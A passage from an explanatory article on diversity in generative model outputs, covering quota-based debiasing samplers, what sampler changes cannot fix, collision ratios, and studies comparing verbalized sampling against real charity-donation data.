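The mistake was to apply one target too widely. Several targets are defensible for a request for a doctor, which leaves gender and race open, whereas a request for a particular historical group largely settles who should appear. An operator who used a quota method such as Debias Anything to impose an even racial split on every prompt would make the same mistake. Avoiding it requires judging which target suits each prompt before sampling starts, and a good diversity score would not reveal the error.

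### What changing the sampler cannot do

A sampler can't restore a mode that the model never learned. Steering can't make the church-image generator produce the people it leaves out. Similarly, reordering a survey question can't add an opinion to which a language model gives no probability. Even a mode that the model did learn can be hard to reach. Male nurses are so rare in Stable Diffusion 1.5's output that Debias Anything still struggled to produce them.

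Extra variety may also not match any real population. If a batch shows A, B and C equally often when the target is 70/25/5, its collision ratio is 0.6, and C appears nearly seven times as often as it should. Minority-seeking samplers have no target share, so turning up their strength makes pictures more unusual without indicating when a group has reached its correct share.

Verbalized sampling can bring outputs closer to a real population, though the stated probabilities are not always the reason. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being persuaded to give to charity, then compared the donations with those in real conversations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.39 with ordinary prompts and 0.29 with plain lists. It fell to 0.25 when a program chose among five replies according to their stated probabilities, and to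 0.20 when the model decided how many replies to list and the program picked one uniformly at random. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations came closer, at 0.12.

These comparisons were possible because the real donations were known. Jang and colleagues point out that for a population nobody has surveyed, there is no way to check in advance whether the model's description is accurate.
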